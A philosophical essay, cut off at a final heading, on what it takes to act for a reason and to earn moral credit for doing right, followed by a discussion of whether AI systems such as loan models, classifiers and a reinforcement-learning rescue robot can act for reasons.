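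A dog digs under a fence because it smells a rabbit on the other side, and a two-year-old brings her crying brother his blanket. Both seem to act for reasons, though probably neither is thinking about reasons as such. Whether they meet a given condition for acting for a reason depends on how demanding that condition is.

The dog and the girl can probably both have a belief and a want that cause the action, if dogs have beliefs. The knowledge condition needn't exclude them either, as it's natural to say that the dog knows there is a rabbit there. On Mantel's account, the girl acts for a reason if she can reliably tell when her brother is upset, is moved by that to comfort him, and manages to fetch the blanket, even though she couldn't explain any of it. If she brings the blanket only because her parents clap, she is in Anna's position.

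The guise of reasons is a harder condition for them to meet. Some philosophers hold that taking something to be a reason means believing that it is one. On that view, the girl needs the concept of a reason, which she doesn't have, so the condition looks too strong. On a rival view, taking something to be a reason is more like perception, so her brother's crying makes fetching the blanket look like the thing to do. It is more plausible that a two-year-old can do this, and perhaps a dog can too. Setiya's approach drops the condition, but if acting for a reason involves a special knowledge of one's own actions, small children might have trouble with that too.

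Adults also act for reasons without thinking about them. Captain Sullenberger landed an Airbus that had lost all engine thrust, and nobody died. He said afterwards that he hadn't been thinking about the lives at stake, and suggested that doing so would have distracted him. It would be perverse to deny that he landed the plane safely for the sake of the people on board. Davidson required only that a person have attitudes from which he could have reasoned to the action, given time and awareness of them, not that he actually do so.

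The table lists the candidate conditions for acting for a normative reason. The number a machine could meet depends on which conditions one keeps and how strictly one reads them.

| Candidate condition | Status |
|---|---|
| The fact obtains and favours the action | Agreed |
| The person does what the fact favours | Agreed |
| The person at least believes the fact, or has some similar contact with it | Agreed |
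| The person acts because of that contact | Agreed, but Anscombe and Mantel deny that the "because" has to be causal |
| The contact leads to the action in the right way, unlike the climber's | Agreed, but Davidson thought nobody could define the right way, and Mantel defines it by three competences |
| The person responds to what makes the fact a reason, as Anna doesn't | Disputed, both as to whether every case needs it and as to whether it takes a desire, knowledge or either |
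| The action manifests a disposition to respond to such reasons | Disputed |
| The person knows the fact | Disputed; Locke asks only that the fact help to explain the action |
| The person takes the fact to favour the action | Disputed, above all if "taking" means believing |
| The person deliberates before acting | Not required, by general agreement |

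## When doing right earns moral credit

Philosophers who disagree about what it takes to act for a reason mostly agree that nobody earns moral credit for doing the right thing by accident. They use "accident" in an unusual sense. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, compares a man who breaks a woman's fall because he happens to be standing under a balcony with a man who saves her on purpose, but only because she owes him money. The second man doesn't save her by accident, but given his motive, it is an accident that he does what is right. Likewise, Kant's shopkeeper chooses her prices carefully to make a profit, and they merely happen to be fair.

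A kind motive doesn't guarantee credit either. In *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, Singh describes Dora, who goes to a concert because misleading evidence has wrongly persuaded her that the proceeds will go to charity. Going is the right thing to do because she promised a friend she would come, but she has forgotten the promise. Dora deserves some credit for her generosity but none for doing the right thing, because she did it by luck, like the man with the stopped clock.

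An act has moral worth only if the person does the right thing from a good motive and that motive is properly connected to the act's rightness. Philosophers disagree about what that connection is.

### What makes the act right, or the fact that it is right

On the right-making-features view, a person earns moral credit only by acting on the features that make the act right. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, imagines two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant urged her to. The gifts do equal good, but only the compassionate donor responds to what makes giving right, so she deserves more praise. Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a similar view, the Coincident Reasons Thesis, on which an act has moral worth if and only if the person's reasons for acting coincide with the reasons that morally justify the act.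 A woman who carries a child out of a burning house because the child would otherwise die, and not for a reward, meets this condition even if she doesn't think about right and wrong at all.

Markovits argues that her account has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, and she counts this against utilitarianism. Trouble could arise, for example, if visiting a lonely friend is right because the visit will produce the most happiness overall. Then someone who goes because her friend is lonely doesn't seem to act on the reason that makes going right. A utilitarian might reply that the friend's loneliness is part of why the visit produces so much happiness.

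On the rival rightness-itself view, which descends from Kant, a person earns moral credit only if she does the right thing because it is right. Paulina Sliwa requires that the person care about doing what's right and know that her act is right. Zoë Johnson King requires only that the person do the right thing deliberately. According to Tal and Tierney's *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (2023), someone can meet Johnson King's requirement by trying to do what she believes is right, even if she doesn't know that it is. So a passer-by who tries with little hope to revive a drowned man may earn credit for saving him, although she didn't know at the time whether she was saving him.

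Sliwa argues that without a concern for rightness even kind people do right only by luck. Her example is Jean, who drives a friend to an important meeting to spare her a great embarrassment. Sliwa asks what Jean would have done if the only way to spare her friend had been to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend. Isserow thinks this is slightly unfair, since very few people are so indiscriminately helpful. Isserow would gladly help a friend set up a computer, but that doesn't mean she would help the friend set off a nuclear bomb. Still, the wish to spare a friend embarrassment does not by itself rule out the killing, and Isserow takes that to be the real worry.

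A concern for rightness doesn't rule out horrors either. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that killing people is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He badly wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Refraining is right, but not because Tamara is Jewish. Sliwa can answer that Ron doesn't know it's right to spare Tamara, since his belief is true by luck. Singh points out that Sliwa's opponents could also require knowledge, by saying that people must act on the features that make an act right and know that those features make it right. Knowledge would then rule out luck on both views, and Ron's case would give no reason to prefer one kind of motive to the other.

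### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that this is stealing from Miss Watson, who has done him no harm. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, can't find one, and decides to do it because he thinks it is right. When the chance comes, he can't go through with it and scolds himself for being weak. Many readers want to give Huck moral credit, but on the rightness-itself view he earns none, because he thinks he is doing wrong.

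Arpaly thinks that whether Huck Finn deserves moral credit for not turning Jim in depends on what stopped him. If it was mere squeamishness at the sight of a man in chains, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests, then Huck is a racist boy who happens to do something good. But Huck and Jim have travelled together on a raft, talked and shared the same superstitions, and Huck has even surprised himself by apologising to Jim. Arpaly concludes that Huck has come to see Jim as a person without noticing it. She contrasts him with people who hold liberal opinions but cross the road when someone of another race appears, since Huck's opinions are racist but his reactions are more egalitarian. On this reading, Huck balks at turning Jim in because Jim is a person, which is also what makes it right to help him.

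Sliwa and Johnson King reply that if this is all there is to Huck's thinking, he does right by accident. Johnson King relies on the principle that if you have no idea your act has a certain property, you can do something with that property only by accident. Cunningham (2021), in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, answers with the example of Johan, a superb portrait painter who has a theory that only paintings of nature can be beautiful. Johan would deny that his portraits are beautiful, but it's no accident that they are.

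Cases of blame also count against the principle. Tal and Tierney mention a driver who knows that his brakes are faulty, drives anyway and hits a pedestrian. He didn't do it deliberately, but it wasn't an accident in any sense that would excuse him. If people can do wrong neither deliberately nor by accident, it's hard to see why they can't do right in the same way, as Huck may have done. Tal and Tierney themselves argue that both kinds of motive can affect how much blame people deserve for doing wrong, and probably how much credit they deserve for doing right.

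Johnson King has since argued that people are praiseworthy both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. She describes this view, from her book *Praiseworthiness*, in the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025). People earn "extra credit" when they deliberately do good in a way that puts praiseworthy concerns into practice, and moral worth is a special case of this. She could therefore praise Huck for caring about Jim and withhold only the credit for having done right. She still disagrees with Arpaly, but less than the early exchanges suggested.

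### Caring about only one thing

Singh thinks both camps give moral credit to people who do right by accident. To argue against the right-making-features view, he describes Jack, a surgeon who sees a snake bite a stranger and cuts near the wound to drain the venom. Suppose cutting is right partly because it will drain the venom. Jack cuts for that reason, but only because draining venom from wounds interests him. Defenders of the view can reply that draining venom has no moral importance in itself, so it isn't a right-making feature in the relevant sense. Singh then changes the case so that Jack wants to save the stranger's life, but saving lives interests him just as draining venom did, and he sees nothing morally significant in it. Singh thinks Jack deserves no more credit than in the first case.

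The second version is less persuasive than the first because it is unclear why Jack wants to save lives. If he does it only for enjoyment, he doesn't care about the stranger. If he wants the stranger to live for the stranger's own sake, many of us would say that he cares about what matters, whatever he thinks about morality.

Howard, in *The Goals of Moral Worth*, proposes that a reason consists of a fact together with a goal. A fan and a hater of the Cubs baseball team might both go to the stadium because the Cubs are playing, one to see them win and the other to see them lose. Similarly, the fact that a donation will help people can move both an altruist and an egoist who gets a pleasant tingle from helping. On Howard's account, the altruist and the egoist give for different reasons, and only the altruist acts for a moral reason. If Howard is right, Markovits needs only a better account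 of what reasons are.

Singh's next case, Hard Truth, is more difficult for Markovits. Anna can either tell a friend something painful or lie to spare her feelings. Anna cares deeply about telling the truth and not at all about her friend's feelings, so she tells the truth without stopping to think. In this case, the truth is more important. Anna is moved by a good reason, and her goal is good. But she would presumably have been just as blunt if the truth had been trivial and the pain terrible. Because she never weighed the truth against her friend's feelings, she seems to deserve no credit for striking the right balance.

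Singh uses the example of Simon to argue against the rightness-itself view. Simon helps a friend move house because it is right, but he thinks the right thing is whatever benefits one's friends and harms one's enemies. He is a milder version of Ron, and his mistake is harder to spot because helping a friend move is so ordinary.

On Singh's account, a right act has moral worth if and only if the person does it on the basis of sufficient moral reasons as such. Moral reasons are sufficient when they favour an act strongly enough to make it right. Acting on them "as such" means acting on them because one takes them to be that strong. Concern for rightness guides the person in weighing these reasons and is not a further reason alongside them. So someone who tells a friend a hard truth earns credit if she is moved by the importance of honesty in that situation and has given due weight to the friend's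 feelings. She needn't consider every trivial reason against telling the truth.

Because Singh gives concern for rightness this modest role, he can answer Michael Smith's complaint that people who want above all to do what's right have made a fetish of morality. Smith says good people care directly about honesty, their friends and children, and justice. Singh replies that only someone who cared about rightness and nothing else would be a fetishist.

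Singh suggests that we admire Huck because we implicitly assume that he tacitly takes Jim's personhood to be a moral reason. Perhaps we do assume this. But if tacit recognition is enough, and Huck can have it while sincerely insisting that he is doing wrong, it is hard to say how Singh's Huck differs from Arpaly's.

### Giving reasons the right weight

Cunningham also thinks that to earn moral credit, people have to understand the force of the reasons they act on, but not that they have to see them as moral reasons. He imagines Lucy, who remembers that she promised to do the school run and does it for that reason, although it clashes with an unimportant meeting. Her promise does make this the right thing to do. But if she had reasoned it through, she would have said that even slightly awkward work meetings generally come before promises to family, except when keeping the promise would also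 make her happy, as it will today. Lucy values keeping promises for its own sake, but she badly misjudges their weight, and Cunningham thinks it is too much of an accident that she gets this one right.

Cunningham concludes that to earn credit, a person must show that she knows how to respond to reasons of the relevant kind. Her know-how must be good enough but needn't be perfect, just as someone can know how to ride a bicycle and still fall off on rough ground. She doesn't have to think that her act is morally right. He imagines a more thoughtful Huck Finn who decides that helping Jim is immoral but that Jim's personhood is a decisive reason to help him anyway, because morality isn't always what matters most. This Huck is wrong only about which reasons to call moral. He earns credit because he gives Jim's personhood its proper weight.

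However, Cunningham denies credit to Huck as Arpaly and Markovits describe him, because this Huck still believes that Miss Watson's property rights outweigh Jim's personhood. This seems harsh, since Huck acts despite his muddled view of property, whereas Lucy keeps this promise because of her muddled view of promises.

Joshua Gert has a different objection to matching people's motives with the reasons for their acts. As he reads the Coincident Reasons Thesis, the two have to match in strength as well as in content. But a normative reason has two kinds of strength. Its requiring strength is its power to make inaction wrong, while its justifying strength is its power to make acceptable an act that would otherwise be wrong or foolish. For example, a stranger's need for a kidney can justify a dangerous operation on a healthy donor without requiring anyone to volunteer. A motive has only one kind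 of strength, so it can't match both.

Markovits could require motivation to match only the requiring strength of reasons. Gert argues that she would then have to say either that nobody ever does more than duty demands or that those who do earn less credit than people who do the bare minimum. The second option would rank the kidney donor below someone who pays his bus fare. Singh's version seems less vulnerable to this objection, since he asks whether the reasons someone acts on are enough to make the act right, not whether they motivate her in exact proportion to their strength.

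### Would she have done it anyway?

Arpaly imagines a world where an invisible hand ensures that the profit motive reliably produces right acts, and places Kant's shopkeeper in it. She thinks his fair pricing is still accidental, just as it's accidental that someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal reads a great novel. Singh agrees that the shopkeeper earns no credit, however reliable he is. On Singh's view, credit depends on the connection between the person's motive and the rightness of the act, not on how the person would fare in other circumstances.

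Even someone with a kind motive can be reliable for the wrong reason. Cunningham describes Daisy, who hears her housemate John cry out in pain and goes upstairs to help. John is a masochist enjoying himself, so there is no reason to help him. But another housemate, Tom, knows Daisy is coming and thinks it would be funny to make her right after all, so he shoots John with a pellet gun, and now John does need help. Suppose Tom is always at home and would play this joke every time. Daisy will then reliably do what there is reason to do, but only because of Tom.

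Cunningham uses the case against accounts based on reliable dispositions, which he takes to include Mantel's three competences. He adds that people manifest know-how only when they succeed, so a pianist who botches a fugue doesn't manifest her ability to play it. Daisy set off when nobody needed help, so presumably her going didn't manifest know-how, and Tom can't change that afterwards. Cunningham gets the right verdict, but it may depend largely on how he defines know-how.

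Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, gives other circumstances a larger role but agrees about the shopkeeper. On her view, a person earns credit only if she does the right thing for the reasons that make it right and would also do so in a range of other normal circumstances. The self-interested shopkeeper fails the first condition, so he earns no credit however reliably he does the right thing. The second condition excludes people who respond to the right reasons, but too weakly.

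Fearnley imagines a politician who volunteers at a food bank both to help her career and to relieve suffering, when either motive alone would be enough. Arpaly and Markovits seem committed to giving her credit, since one of her motives is good. Fearnley asks what she would do if the newspapers planned to call her a hypocrite because her own welfare reforms had driven people to the food bank. If she would stay at home then, and in many similar situations, Fearnley argues that she earns no credit for volunteering now. Ferguson has proposed a gentler test, which is to remove the selfish motive instead of turning it against the act. For the politician, this would mean asking whether she would volunteer if the press took no interest. Fearnley defends the tougher test by arguing that the politician treats her career as a reason, so it's fair to ask what she would do if that reason counted against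 volunteering.

What someone would have done in other circumstances doesn't always affect the credit they deserve. Aisha runs a marathon for charity, but she wouldn't have run it if she had tripped on a loose shoelace at the start and broken her ankle. That could easily have happened, but the possibility doesn't reduce the credit she deserves. So Fearnley counts only normal circumstances, meaning those that are statistically usual and in line with how things are supposed to go. This helps answer Markovits's objection to counterfactual tests, which uses the example of a dog-lover who risks his life to save some strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had been in danger too. On Fearnley's view, we can ignore what he would have done, because dogs and groups of strangers rarely need heroic rescue at the same time.

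Fearnley also uses normal circumstances to measure how much credit someone deserves. Lola and Kirke each give a £500 bonus to UNICEF for good reasons. Lola does it at once, while Kirke paces for hours, wanting to spend the money on himself. Fearnley supposes that Kirke's good motive has a strength of 50 and his selfish desire a strength of 49, while Lola's good motive has a strength of 40 and she has no opposing desire. If credit depended on the strength of the good motive, as Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold, Kirke would deserve more. Fearnley thinks this is wrong because it penalises Lola for not being tempted. On Fearnley's account, Kirke deserves little credit if he would have kept the money on a day when he was hungry or irritable.

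Fearnley's test has a problem, because what is normal depends on where a person lives. A shopkeeper might care a little about honesty and a great deal about profit. In a town where fair dealing has always been profitable, she passes the test, because in normal circumstances her two motives never conflict. If she moves to a town where cheating is often profitable, she may fail it, although nothing about her has changed. It seems odd that she would deserve credit for charging a fair price in the first town but not for charging the same price for the same reasons in the second.

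Isserow thinks that philosophers on both sides have asked too much of non-accidental rightness. They want credit to depend only on the motives a person actually had, but they also want those motives to guarantee that she would have done right in other circumstances. Even Sliwa, who objects to judging Jean by what she would have done, favours moral knowledge because it links motive to right action in a way that would hold if circumstances changed. Isserow proposes that it is enough that a person acts competently from morally relevant concerns.

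This seems closer to the truth. The landlord who tears up an eviction notice when he sees a child packing his toys deserves credit for it, even if on most mornings he wouldn't have looked. What he would have done on other mornings is evidence about his character, and perhaps about whether the boy's plight was what moved him, but it doesn't take away the credit he earned on this one. Fearnley comes close to agreeing at the end of her paper, where she calls counterfactuals an "epistemic tool". She says that the robustness of the motive confers worth, and that what the person would have done in other circumstances is a way of measuring that robustness.

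Someone can be reliable without earning moral credit, like Arpaly's shopkeeper, or earn credit without being reliable, like the landlord. A long record of right decisions is good evidence that more will follow while whatever has kept them right stays in place, but it is poor evidence of what that is. Credit is evidence of what a person responds to, so it gives some reason to expect her to do right even when doing so no longer benefits her. It is weaker evidence of how often she will be right, because someone can act well for the right reasons once and be forgetful, badly informed or easily tempted the rest of the time.

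The shopkeeper's customers mostly need reliability, and so do the applicants whose loans a model decides, whether or not a model could ever deserve moral credit. But finding out whether that reliability will last requires looking at cases where the good reason and the other motive would lead to different actions. If the customers want to know how the shopkeeper will act when her competitors close, they will learn more from one day when honesty cost her money than from ten years when it was profitable.

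## Whether an AI system can act for a reason

Suppose a loan model approves an applicant because her income covers the repayments. Her income explains the output, but it may not have been the model's reason for approving her. If it was, the model had its own grounds, which the bank could give to anyone who asked. Otherwise, nobody approved her for that reason unless a person at the bank did.

The usual argument that AI systems never act for reasons has three premises:

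1. To act for a reason, one must take some consideration to favour what one does.
2. Taking a consideration to favour something requires a certain kind of mind, one with beliefs, desires or conscious feelings.
3. AI systems have no such mind.

If all three premises are true, a machine can at most act in accordance with reasons. The first premise is the guise of reasons, which Setiya rejects even for human beings. Few people in the debate about machines follow him; most argue instead about how much mental capacity it takes to treat one thing as favouring another, and whether any machine has enough.

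### What sceptics think is missing

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, applies the distinction between explanatory and motivating reasons to machines. There are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, and we can find them in its programming and surroundings. It is harder to say whether a robot can act on considerations that it takes to favour its behaviour. A lift door reopens because an engineer fitted a sensor and somebody's foot broke the beam, but nobody supposes that the door took anything to favour reopening.

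Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser denied in 2015 that autonomous weapons could act for reasons. They considered two accounts of what it is to take something as a reason. For T. M. Scanlon, it means having a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason. For Mark Schroeder, it means that a consideration strikes you as salient, so that you find yourself thinking about it when you think about the action. They held that AI can have neither attitude, so a weapon that fires only at legitimate targets still doesn't fire because they are legitimate. The claim about salience seems to need more argument. If salience only means that a consideration keeps coming up when a system works out what to do, it seems like something an engineer could build. Ruling that out requires the further claim that salience must be felt.

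Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, describes an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human moral agent but feels nothing. This moral zombie gives to charity and betrays its friends without pleasure or guilt. Véliz argues that it couldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in some of what they do. If a robot offers to carry the shopping of anyone it sees struggling, its behavior accords with ethics, but Véliz says the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason. The robot doesn't want to relieve the person's aching arms and doesn't know what aching arms feel like.

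James Moor proposed a category of machines that could work out ethical problems for themselves, and so act from ethics and not merely in accordance with it. He distinguished them from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz rejects the distinction because she thinks only a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure and pain, can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately.

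Part of her argument is that algorithms are rigid. A program that finds vulnerable people and sells them worthless college degrees can't decide to look for more ethical work, and a killer robot can't become a pacifist after thinking about its victims. She says you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it one way or another.

This was a fair description of the programs she discussed, but it does not fit today's agents built on language models. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that these agents can reflect capably on moral questions and adjust their plans in response to feedback. You can talk one out of a plan by explaining what is wrong with it. Véliz could reply that this is still a program producing its output. But she denies that a moral zombie is a moral agent, even though it too would change its mind when given a good argument,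 so her case has to rest on the absence of feeling.

If someone asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie steps off. But it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason it was given. She thinks people need only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not experience of the very pain they respond to, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

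Her argument is most convincing for reasons of this kind, where a feeling makes the fact a reason. Many reasons don't depend on feelings in this way. If Cassidy has promised to meet a friend for lunch, she has a reason to go even if the friend wouldn't mind being stood up, and it is hard to see why she would need to know what pain is like to grasp that reason. An applicant's ability to afford the repayments is also a reason to lend to her, whatever anyone feels. A defender of Véliz might say that promises and loans matter only because people can be hurt or disappointed, but that is a large claim about ethics, and many philosophers would reject it.

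Véliz also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, we may excuse the people who designed, bought and supervised them. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine can have reasons.

### Reasons as information that does a job

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) offers an account on which a program can have motivating reasons. In its example, a personnel manager called Herbert uses a program that recommends which job applicants to keep. When he disagrees with the program about an applicant called April, he wants to know why it recommended against her, and the paper argues that he should get its motivating reasons. A motivating reason favours an action in the agent's eyes, but the paper doesn't take this to require awareness. It defines a motivating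 reason as information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output. This information can be false, as Othello's was.

They treat reasoning in the same way. If a system is disposed to reach certain conclusions when it has certain information, it has the functional profile of a reasoner, and they are willing to say that it reasons. They call this sense of reasoning "deflationary" and don't claim that anything richer is going on inside the system.

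A piece of information can play a quite specific role in a decision. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and both Herbert and the program know this. The program treats the bribe as a disabler, meaning that it stops the Yale degree from counting in her favour. It also treats the bribe as a reason against hiring her, as evidence of a lack of integrity. Herbert, who has low morals, agrees that the degree no longer counts, but he regards the bribe as a reason to hire her, since a rich and well-connected family could be useful to the company. If someone told Herbert only that the program would have recommended April but for the bribe, he couldn't tell whether it counted the bribe against her or merely stopped counting the degree. A reason explanation therefore includes more than the fact that a feature is part of the basis of a decision.

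Such roles may be hard to find inside a trained model. The model may have no decision process in the relevant sense, as a person may ride a bicycle without any theory of balance. It may have one that is spread over too many artificial neurons for anyone to locate, or one that is too complicated for people to grasp. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons people give for their own actions are also simplifications of something far more complex. If a model has no inner reasoning to report, they think we can still produce good enough explanations by interpreting its behaviour from outside.

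Baum and colleagues suggest explaining a complicated model by building simpler stand-ins to which we can properly attribute reasons. Existing tools such as LIME, a widely used explanation method, already do something similar. LIME builds a much simpler model that gives nearly the same answers as the original for cases close to the one in question. If LIME highlights the long neck in a picture that the original model labels "giraffe", we might say that the neck was the model's reason.

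An obvious objection is that this account applies too widely. Information about the temperature helps determine what a thermostat does, but few people would say that thermostats act for reasons. Baum and colleagues can accept that the loose sense covers thermostats, and add that more interesting systems use information in more interesting ways, for instance by treating some facts as disablers. But then their account contradicts the sceptics less than it seems to. Sandis asked whether robots take considerations to favour what they do, and showing that a consideration determines what a robot does doesn't answer that question.

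Schmidt and colleagues later argued that AI systems have practical reasons. Their argument goes further because it begins from how well the systems work. Baum and colleagues had already suggested how success might be relevant. They say that a system that works well responds to facts that are normative reasons across a broad range of situations, so its good recommendations are not mere luck. If a loan model approves sound borrowers in many towns, in good years and bad, then saying that it approves them because they can afford the repayments explains its success much better than a list of its numerical settings would.

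This is a good argument that a successful model tracks something connected with the reasons, at least if its successes are too varied for a shortcut to explain. But even broad success doesn't show that it acts for those reasons. In Arpaly's imagined world, where an invisible hand always makes honesty profitable, a profit-seeking shopkeeper always acts honestly, but never because it is honest.

### Do reasons have to be felt?

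The functional account seems to leave out belief and desire. But if a belief can exist without feeling, a sceptic can't rule out machine beliefs just by observing that machines feel nothing. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team that wants to build a robot that is a moral agent but cannot make it conscious, and argues that the team could in principle succeed. By consciousness she means phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. The robot would still need access consciousness, meaning that its information is available to memory and reasoning.

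Semler argues that the states action seems to require, namely belief, desire and intention, need not involve any feeling. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and uses this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but there is nothing it is like for her to believe it. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any craving for it. She may ultimately want a feeling of fulfilment, but if satisfying a desire causes that feeling, the feeling is distinct from the desire, because causes are distinct from their effects. Ambre's arm may feel heavy when she raises it, but her intention to raise it has no feel of its own.

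A weakness of these examples is that Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious. Perhaps an unfelt desire counts as a desire only because it belongs to someone who can feel. A heart surgeon can operate with a numb foot, but that doesn't show that someone numb all over could operate. Semler says her argument is about the capacity for moral agency, not its exercise in particular cases, so she needs more than examples of unfelt states.

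She offers a survey of theories of belief. On one theory, believing something means having an inner representation of it. On another, it means showing the right pattern of behaviour, and on a third, being in a state with the right causes and effects. None of them makes feeling a condition of belief, so anyone who thinks that belief requires a conscious believer needs a different theory. Her case about desire is less complete, because it is easier to suspect that nothing would matter to a being that had never felt anything.

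Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that people competently judge whether others are moral agents without first finding out whether they are conscious, which suggests that consciousness isn't a condition of moral agency. One reply is that we do know that other humans are conscious, so Gudmunsen restates the point for non-humans, since we really don't know whether they are. Another reply is that a condition can be real even if it is hard to check. This seems right, since Kant thought acting from duty mattered more than anything, though it is also hard to check whether someone has done so.

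Gudmunsen also argues that functional states of the right kind are beliefs and desires, and that many artificial agents already have them. But he thinks these agents lack autonomy, and that a machine that gets moral questions right by deferring to its designers' judgment may respond to moral reasons but isn't responsible for what it does. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that language models and reinforcement-learning systems don't have mental states, whether those are inner representations or what an interpreter would attribute to make sense of behaviour. She says these systems also lack moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons, though future machines might have both. Semler and Gudmunsen both reject the consciousness requirement and deny that there are any artificial moral agents yet, but they disagree about whether today's machines have beliefs.

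The debate has since moved to political philosophy. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether a machine without feelings could be a person in the sense John Rawls used in *Political Liberalism*. Such a person has the capacities for a conception of the good and for a sense of justice. Rawls described the sense of justice as including the capacity to act from a public conception of justice, and not merely in accordance with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience. They don't believe current systems have either capacity, or that later ones will develop them spontaneously. They think someone would have to deliberately design systems to have them, and that this may soon be possible.

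Their argument is narrower than Semler's. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that people with very different views of the mind could share, so he had reason to keep consciousness out of it. Someone who thinks that acting from justice requires feeling may conclude that Rawls's conception is merely political and doesn't tell us what acting for a reason is.

### Graff's objection

Even if an unconscious machine could act for reasons, the models we have might not. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that they do not, drawing on the two main families of theories about reason explanations. On causal or dispositional theories, such as Davidson's and Mantel's, reasons explain an action through the agent's states. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model, one whose workings nobody can follow, could ground the attitude of taking something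 to count in favour. On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must then be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought the cited consideration mattered. This makes sense only if the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs that we can recognise.

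Suppose Herbert rejects an applicant for lack of experience, and she asks why experience matters. He can say that the new manager will have to run the night shift alone. If she asks why that matters, he can talk about accidents. With the giraffe picture, we can say only that the long neck made the label more likely, and that training on thousands of pictures produced this effect. That explains how the neck came to affect the output, but not why it seemed a good ground for the label. Graff recommends treating the results of such methods as causal explanations, because he thinks that calling them reasons raises false expectations and may lead people to rely on the systems too much.

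He is right about most of today's explanation tools. Explaining a complicated model through a simpler one seems especially vulnerable, because the simpler model's reasons may differ from the original's. For example, a simple model might match a loan model's decision on every applicant in one district by using income, while the loan model uses something correlated with income there.

The best answer to Graff starts with the causal theories, which also have to explain how a human being's states amount to taking something to count in favour of an action. They do so by describing what the states do. If a system weighs a consideration against others, stops counting it when something disables it, and gives it up when the evidence changes, then on a dispositional theory there may be nothing further for its states to ground. Graff could reply with Quinn's man who turns on radios for no reason, whose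 case shows that having a disposition isn't the same as seeing a point in what one does. But his disposition is crude, since he would turn on radios whatever anyone told him about them. If a system's tendencies change in all the ways a reasonable person's would, it is much less obvious that the system sees no point in what it does.

Graff has a better case against image classifiers under the interpretative theories, but some machines aren't like image classifiers. A system that pursues recognisable aims and can say why one thing matters to another might meet the interpreter's conditions, if what it says is accurate. Graff's conclusion concerns black-box models and the methods designed to explain them, and we can accept it for a heat map over a photograph without accepting it for every machine.

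Baum and colleagues argue that people's reasons are simplifications too, so simplified reasons should be enough for machines. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* objects that human and machine decisions are not equally opaque. One difference is that people who give reasons usually have to live up to them. Herbert will look dishonest if he says he turned someone down for lack of experience and then hires a beginner the next day, so he has some motive to act on the reason he gave. When LIME reports that a neck was decisive, the classifier does not change. An explanation tool could be connected to a model so that its reports constrained later outputs, but that would be a different sort of machine.

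### An agent built to follow moral reasons

In 2024, Kevin Baum, Lisa Dargasz and others proposed building reasons into a machine's design rather than looking for them inside a finished model. Dargasz built a prototype, described in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. A common way to make such a system behave ethically is to reward it for good behaviour. Dargasz objects that this ties the system to one family of moral theories, those that judge rightness purely by results.

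Her simulated robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge from the north shore of a river to the south shore. People wander about, and some fall into the water, where they soon drown unless the robot rescues them. If the robot bumps into someone on the bridge, it may push that person in.

A separate reasoning unit contains what Dargasz calls a reason-theory, which follows John Horty's account of reasons as default rules. A default rule leads from a fact to a conclusion that stands unless something overrides it. One rule leads from D, the fact that someone is in the water, to φ_R, the obligation to rescue. Another leads from B, the fact that someone is on the bridge, to φ_C, the obligation not to push anyone in. When both facts hold and the robot can't meet both obligations, a ranking of the rules determines which obligation prevails.

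If the robot starts without the rule about rescue, it will roll past a drowning person and deliver its package. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people affected by the robot, tells it afterwards that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The reasoning unit adds the rule, and from then on the robot counts the fact that someone is in the water as a reason. It learns how to rank the two obligations in the same way, from corrections in cases where they conflict.

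The robot also has to act on its obligations. A technique called shielding enforces prohibitions by blocking any move that would violate one, and the robot chooses among the remaining moves. Shielding is not enough for a duty to do something, so when the robot infers that it must rescue someone, it hands control to another part of the system, trained specifically for rescues. Otherwise it continues its delivery.

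In the first tests the robot learned its rules from corrections, and its behaviour conformed to the obligations it inferred. But Dargasz used a rule-based program as the judge. The experiments therefore show that a robot can learn a set of rules from a judge that already has them, but not that real judges would agree with one another or that their corrections would be wise.

Dargasz's example of sound reasoning is a robot that has learned to rank rescuing people above not pushing them, and so pushes somebody off a bridge to reach a person who is drowning. She thinks this is arguably justifiable. Many people will think that whether it is justifiable depends on the chances of saving each person, which a fixed ranking doesn't take into account. Dargasz also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem.

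### Three machines and the conditions

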